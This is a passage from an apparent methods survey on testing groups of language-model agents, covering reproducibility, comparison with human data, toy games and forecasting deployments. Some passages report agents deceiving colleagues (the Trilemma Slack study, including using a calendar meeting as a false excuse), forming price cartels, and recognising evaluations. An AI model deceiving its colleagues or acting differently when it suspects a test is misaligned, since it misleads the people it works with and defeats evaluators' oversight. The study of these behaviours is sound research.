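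Another option is to record every model reply and play the recordings back. This reproduces a run exactly, even with a hosted model, and lets others check what happened. It can't show what would have happened otherwise, because once a researcher changes one message, the agents that read it need new replies.

Exact reproduction matters most for finding bugs and tracing failures. To learn how a population usually behaves, researchers only need new runs to follow the same overall pattern. Random differences between batches do little harm if there are enough runs. An unannounced model update is much worse because it can change the pattern itself. Alisch and colleagues therefore used an open-weight model, and they fixed both the model and its serving software with digital fingerprints before the first world began.

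Zheng and colleagues compared agents with and without discussion on five additional models. The average difference was positive for all five, which would happen by chance one time in 32. But the DeepSeek runs with discussion used "deepseek-chat" and those without used "deepseek-v4-flash", and they did not record the exact versions. DeepSeek's small difference could therefore come from a change of model. Without DeepSeek, the chance that all the differences would be positive rises to one in 16. Researchers who depend on a hosted model can reduce this risk by alternating between conditions instead of finishing one before starting the other, so that an update affects both.

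### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a short table with one row per world, giving its condition, seed and main results. Zheng and colleagues list the average questionnaire shift for every run in their main comparison. Readers can therefore redo the test and see that, in one scenario, every run with discussion had a larger average shift (at least 1.38) than any run without it (at most 1.19). They could do neither if the paper reported only an average over all agents.

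The table should include runs that crashed or that the researchers stopped, with the reasons. Otherwise readers can't tell whether ten successful worlds came from ten attempts or thirty. Researchers should also say which outcome they chose as the main one, and when. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't register their choice of the personality questionnaire with anyone outside the team, but they settled the design of the solo-reflection condition before looking at its results.

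To repeat a study, others need the testbed's code, the exact prompts and personas, the starting state, and the settings for memory, timing and sampling. They also need the model's exact version or, if the developer doesn't disclose it, the model's name and the dates of the runs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes SILICA, an open set of games for groups of agents with versioned environments and recorded seeds. It also publishes the sources of the human results it uses for comparison, so others can check them.

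Reanalysis requires the event logs and, ideally, the saved agent states. The forum study stored each run as a separate database. Zheng and colleagues' release includes raw answers and run settings, so others can verify the numbers without calling a model. Alisch and colleagues offer their analysis scripts and derived data on request but have not released their proprietary platform. Outsiders could check their statistics but would have to build their own platform to run an eleventh world. Complete logs are especially important for studies of hosted models, because nobody can rerun the experiment once the developer retires the model.

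## When results carry over to real deployments

Repeated runs show whether a result recurs in the same testbed, but not whether it holds elsewhere, because every run shares the testbed's flaws. What counts as a flaw depends on whether the agents stand in for people or are being studied as AI agents.

### Stand-ins for people, or agents in their own right

Some researchers use AI agents as stand-ins for people, to learn how a human group might react to a new rule or a rumour. Others want to know how the agents themselves will behave once companies deploy them. Suppose that letting group members pay to punish each other makes people contribute more to a shared fund but makes agents contribute less. The agents have then failed as substitutes for people, but researchers studying deployment have a useful warning against letting agents fine each other.

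Simulations of people need to match human data, while tests meant to predict how deployed agents will behave need harnesses, incentives and counterparts like those the agents will have. The two aims are easy to confuse because both kinds of study use the same games, personas and simulated social networks. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou et al., 2025) proposes criteria for simulating people and excludes studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. Roytburg and Ippolito based their simulated network on these criteria even though they were studying how AI agents respond to each other.

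### The same average from different individuals

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In each round, a player either cooperated with all neighbours or defected against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. The agents saw their neighbours' previous choices and earnings. The researchers called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise.

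Nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers chose Llama 4, which came closest to the human average, for their main analysis. As among people, cooperation fell early and then settled, and it reached similar levels in a regular grid and in an uneven network where players had 2 to 16 neighbours. The table also covers versions where neighbours changed every round. Spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

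| Network | Average, people | Average, agents | Spread, people | Spread, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

In three of the four networks, the agents behaved much more like one another than the people did. Their decision rules also differed from people's. In the grid, for example, after defecting, agents responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from people. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with programs that chose at random, cooperation in the fixed networks rose and fell more as it did among people, but the decision rules still didn't match.

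Agents can match people's average cooperation rate and still respond differently to a new rule. Suppose 40 out of 100 people always cooperate and 60 never do, while each of 100 agents cooperates at random 40 per cent of the time. Both groups average 40 per cent. If a new rule excludes everyone who defected in the last round, the remaining people will all cooperate, but the remaining agents will still cooperate only 40 per cent of the time. A researcher who tested the rule on the agents, and relied on the matching averages to apply the result to people, would wrongly conclude that the rule has no effect on people's cooperation rate.

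Even the match in averages is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers already had the human results and picked the best-fitting of nine models.

For the second aim, it doesn't matter that the agents differ from people. The large differences between models are more relevant, because they suggest that replacing the base model can change how much a population cooperates. But the agents only picked a colour each round, with no tools, no principal and no way to talk to each other, so their cooperation rates are a poor guide to how deployed agents would negotiate.

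### Changes of design and changes of presentation

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Raad Bin Tareaf describes SILICA, a set of games for comparing agents with people and testing how much the results depend on the set-up. Bin Tareaf ran twelve open-weight models, all small enough for a single consumer graphics card, through five games.

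In one game, four players receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 points but the group gains. People typically contribute about half their points in the first round and about 15 per cent in the tenth. Eight of the eleven models with enough data started within 10 percentage points of the human figure, but none ended that close. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first. When players could spend points to punish each other, contributions fell significantly in four of nine models, whereas in the human experiment they rose. Bin Tareaf concludes that researchers can use these agents to form hypotheses about how an interaction begins, but not to predict how it develops.

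He then changed one feature of the set-up at a time. Presentation changes gave the agents the same information in another form, such as a persona written as a table instead of a sentence. Design changes altered the content or the conditions, such as a selfish persona, a shorter memory, a larger group or an instruction to reason step by step. Design changes significantly affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and presentation changes did so in 8 of 71. The other comparisons don't rule out an effect, because most changed conditions had only ten runs.

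Many of the design effects are reasonable, since an agent with a selfish persona should act differently. The presentation effects are harder to defend. For example, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less when the same two actions appeared in the opposite order. A researcher simulating people would have no good reason to prefer either order, yet would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they used.

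The 56 design effects aren't a defect in a study of agents in their own right, because deployed agents will also have different instructions and memories, and their behaviour should be expected to vary. But a result from one set-up may apply only to that set-up, so researchers should vary the features that will differ in deployment. If agents are sensitive to the order of options, a marketplace could change their behaviour by rearranging a menu. We can't tell from these small models whether frontier agents have the same weakness.

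### Six criteria for simulating people

Zhou and colleagues set out six criteria, known by their initials, PIMMUR. In a revision dated September 2026, they applied the criteria to 576 studies from 350 papers. The last column of the table adapts the criteria to studies of agents in their own right, which the originals don't cover.

| Criterion | Requirement when agents stand in for people | Studies that met it | Counterpart for agents as agents |
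|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% | The mix of models and prompts in deployment, even if the agents are nearly identical |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | 92.6% | The same, through the channels deployed agents use |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% | The memory that deployed agents have |
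| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents towards the behaviour under study | 46.7% | Instructions that real principals would give |
| Unawareness | Agents can't work out what the experiment tests | 37.7% | The same |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | 36.1% | Comparison with records of deployed agents |

Only 14 of the studies met all six criteria. The percentages leave out studies that didn't report enough to judge, and some of the standards were lenient. For example, a study could meet the Profile criterion just by giving its agents roles.

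The two aims conflict most over minimal control. In the vending games, Andon Labs told agents that only their final bank balance counted. A study of whether people form cartels of their own accord should avoid that instruction. But if shop owners will tell their agents to maximise profit, a study of those agents should include it.

Zhou and colleagues also redesigned and repeated five published experiments. One had been presented as evidence that confirmation bias leads agents to believe fake news, but its prompt included an instruction to show that bias. When the researchers removed only that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent, which is convincing evidence that the instruction contributed to the original result.

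Another of the five experiments is harder to interpret. In the original version, each agent read how many others had chosen each answer and often switched to the majority's choice. In the new version, it had to infer the others' opinions from a discussion, and it switched less often. The agents may have been less inclined to follow the majority, or less sure what the majority thought. In a third experiment, on how social networks grow, the main pattern still appeared after the redesign, so a study that breaks one of the criteria can still be right.

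### The dispute over toy games

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that further experiments with the prisoner's dilemma would reveal little about advanced agents. Such games leave out most of what a deployed agent faces. Agents' choices can depend on irrelevant wording, and the games are probably in their training data. Agents may also recognise a scenario as a test if it looks nothing like their usual work.

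Tilli also objects that models may cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing their own goals. People could mistake this cooperation for safe behaviour, although it might disappear in a more capable model. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because agents in the 2026 vending games, such as the one that undercut its own cartel, pursued profit quite skilfully.

Tilli proposes measuring the properties of agents that lead to cooperation or conflict. Her list has five groups: what motivates an agent, how well it understands itself and others, how it communicates and makes commitments, how it treats social norms, and how well it reasons strategically. Researchers would have to find out how strongly an agent has a property and how that property affects groups. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a conference version of the proposal, adds properties that appear only when an agent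 interacts with others.

Trustworthiness shows how this could work. Researchers could give an agent many different tasks in which keeping a promise is costly and record how often it keeps its word. Suppose three sellers have agreed on a minimum price, and each independently keeps the agreement with probability q each day. The average time until the first breach is

1 / (1 − q³) days

The agreement should last about 3.7 days if q is 0.9 and about 34 days if q is 0.99. Researchers could run the market to test these predictions. If the agreements last much longer than predicted, the calculation is missing something, such as fear of a price war.

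Tilli accepts that full scenarios are useful for testing predictions like this one. She also acknowledges that leaving out or misdefining an important property could undermine the analysis.

Simple games are useful because they isolate causes, and SILICA has two good examples. The first uses the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of 100 points. If the second player rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player got 40 points for rejecting. A player who wants the most points should then reject any offer below 40, but people in the standard game typically reject only offers below about a third of the total. Most models never offered each other between 30 and 40 points, so he gave each model fixed offers from 10 to 50 points to see which threshold it used.

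Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason, put the boundary between rejecting and accepting offers in the right place. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests it was following the memorized human pattern. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

In the other example, 24 agents met in pairs and tried to agree on a name from a list of ten. With several models, the agents agreed from the first meeting, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, the agents still settled on one name with most of these models, but it took them 75 to 129 meetings. The shared order had made agreement look easier than it was. A similar cue would be much harder to notice in a simulated town with 120 tools.

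Researchers can also isolate causes in realistic scenarios. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company's Slack workspace in which five agents, all on the same model, help staff two projects. Alice and Carol have each told colleagues in confidence that they won't work with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents can read these messages, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. Among the agents on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave a false or misleading reason, although nobody had told them to deceive.

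In one variation, a colleague asks to meet Alice at 4 pm, the only time Bob is free. In 28 of 70 runs, Alice's agent gave this meeting as a reason to refuse the project with Bob. In a control condition where Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent asked the colleague for another time or turned down the 4 pm slot in 58 of 62 runs, and Alice joined Bob's project in every run. The comparison shows that the agent refused because Alice wanted to avoid Bob, not because of the meeting. A simple game would be cheaper to run, but it wouldn't have shown how agents use a calendar to mislead colleagues.

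### Agents that recognise the game or the test

Zhou and colleagues showed the instructions from their 576 studies to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each experiment was about. The models were right 65 per cent of the time overall, and about 91 per cent of the time for games about public goods and shared resources, the category that includes GovSim's fishing lake. Older models had averaged 51 per cent on an earlier set of 39 papers, but those papers covered different studies, so the change in models may not explain the whole increase.

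In SILICA, whether a model could name a game when asked did not predict how it played. But remembered patterns can influence an agent even when they no longer make sense. People often defect in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma because nobody can retaliate afterwards. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Changing the payoffs is therefore a better test for memorised behaviour than asking a model whether it knows the game.

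An agent can also recognise that it is in a test even if it doesn't know the game. Taraz and colleagues report that agents in a simulated workspace often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. Such remarks are an incomplete measure of how often agents suspect a test, because developers of closed models don't reveal the raw reasoning and an agent may not mention its suspicion.

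Keyword searches can overcount how often agents suspect they are being tested. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a search of 1,680 single-agent runs for words such as "evaluator" and "simulation". Most of the matches were ordinary parts of the task. The clear cases of suspicion came mainly from a Gemini Pro model and usually accompanied a refusal or safe behaviour. If agents behave well because they suspect a test, the testbed will make them look safer than they are.

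One agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation can affect all the others. If it writes on a shared forum that the market is probably simulated, the rest may change their behaviour even if they would never have suspected this themselves. Researchers should therefore record when the idea first appears and which agents read it. They could also run the same market with more and less realistic details. If cartels form in 20 per cent of the artificial-looking markets and 40 per cent of the realistic ones, the 20 per cent figure is a poor estimate for deployment.

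Agents also mistake real deployments for simulations. Taraz and colleagues cite an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute about agents that were acting on the real internet but repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation, and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people. Reckless behaviour by an agent that thinks nothing is real can therefore carry over to deployment, so researchers shouldn't dismiss it as a product of the testbed.

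### Predicting a field result in advance

The most direct way to find out whether a testbed's results carry over is to publish a prediction about a real deployment and then compare it with what happens. For example, before a manufacturer lets its agents negotiate deliveries with its suppliers' agents, researchers could predict how many negotiations per hundred will end in a dispute that a person has to settle.

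The researchers first build a testbed with the same base models, tools and memory as the planned deployment. They give the agents the instructions that the companies plan to use, and include suppliers' agents from the same developers in the same proportions. They also define "dispute" so that they can count disputes the same way in the testbed and in the field. If the companies keep their prompts secret, the researchers have to guess them and should run several plausible versions.

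Next they run the testbed several times and calculate a range for the field result. The field is a single new world, so the range has to allow for how much individual worlds vary. With n runs, an average of m and a standard deviation of s, a 95 per cent prediction range is approximately

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t depends on the number of runs and is 2.26 for ten. If ten runs average 12 disputes per hundred negotiations with a standard deviation of 3, the range is 12 ± 7.1, or about 5 to 19. The margin of error for the average alone would be only ± 2.1, but that describes the average of many testbed worlds, not what one real market will do.

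The researchers then publish the range, the method and the exact versions of the models before the deployment starts, so they can't keep adjusting the testbed to fit the outcome and the models can't have read about the outcome during training.

The researchers should also publish a simple rival forecast, since a wide range is easy to hit. Suppose 15 per cent of last year's negotiations between human staff ended in disputes, and the rival forecast is that the agents will match that rate. If 17 per cent of the agents' negotiations end in disputes, the result lies inside the testbed's range, but last year's figure was off by 2 percentage points and the testbed's average by 5, so the manufacturer would have been better off with the simple forecast. One deployment isn't enough to settle which method is better, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with other companies.

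Finally, the researchers state the conditions under which the prediction held. For example, it may have held for companies with up to a hundred agents running on two particular models, but failed where suppliers could message each other privately. If so, the researchers can add private messaging to the testbed and make a new prediction for the next company. They would also need to retest the prediction after a major model update.

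Neither comparison with human data above meets this standard. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues selected their main model by how well it fitted results they already had. Bin Tareaf came closer by publicly releasing his main analysis plan and allowed margins of error about three hours before the first run. But the human results had been in print for years, so the models may have learned them. Both studies also compared their results with laboratory experiments on people, so neither tested a prediction about deployed agents.

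Anthropic's Project Deal would have been a good place to test a prediction. Before the agents traded, researchers could have simulated the market from Claude's interviews with the volunteers and published a forecast of the number of deals and the typical price. They could then have compared the forecast with the real results. A simulation that got the number of deals right could still have missed problems such as the duplicate snowboard, so the forecast should also have covered how many buyers would regret a purchase.
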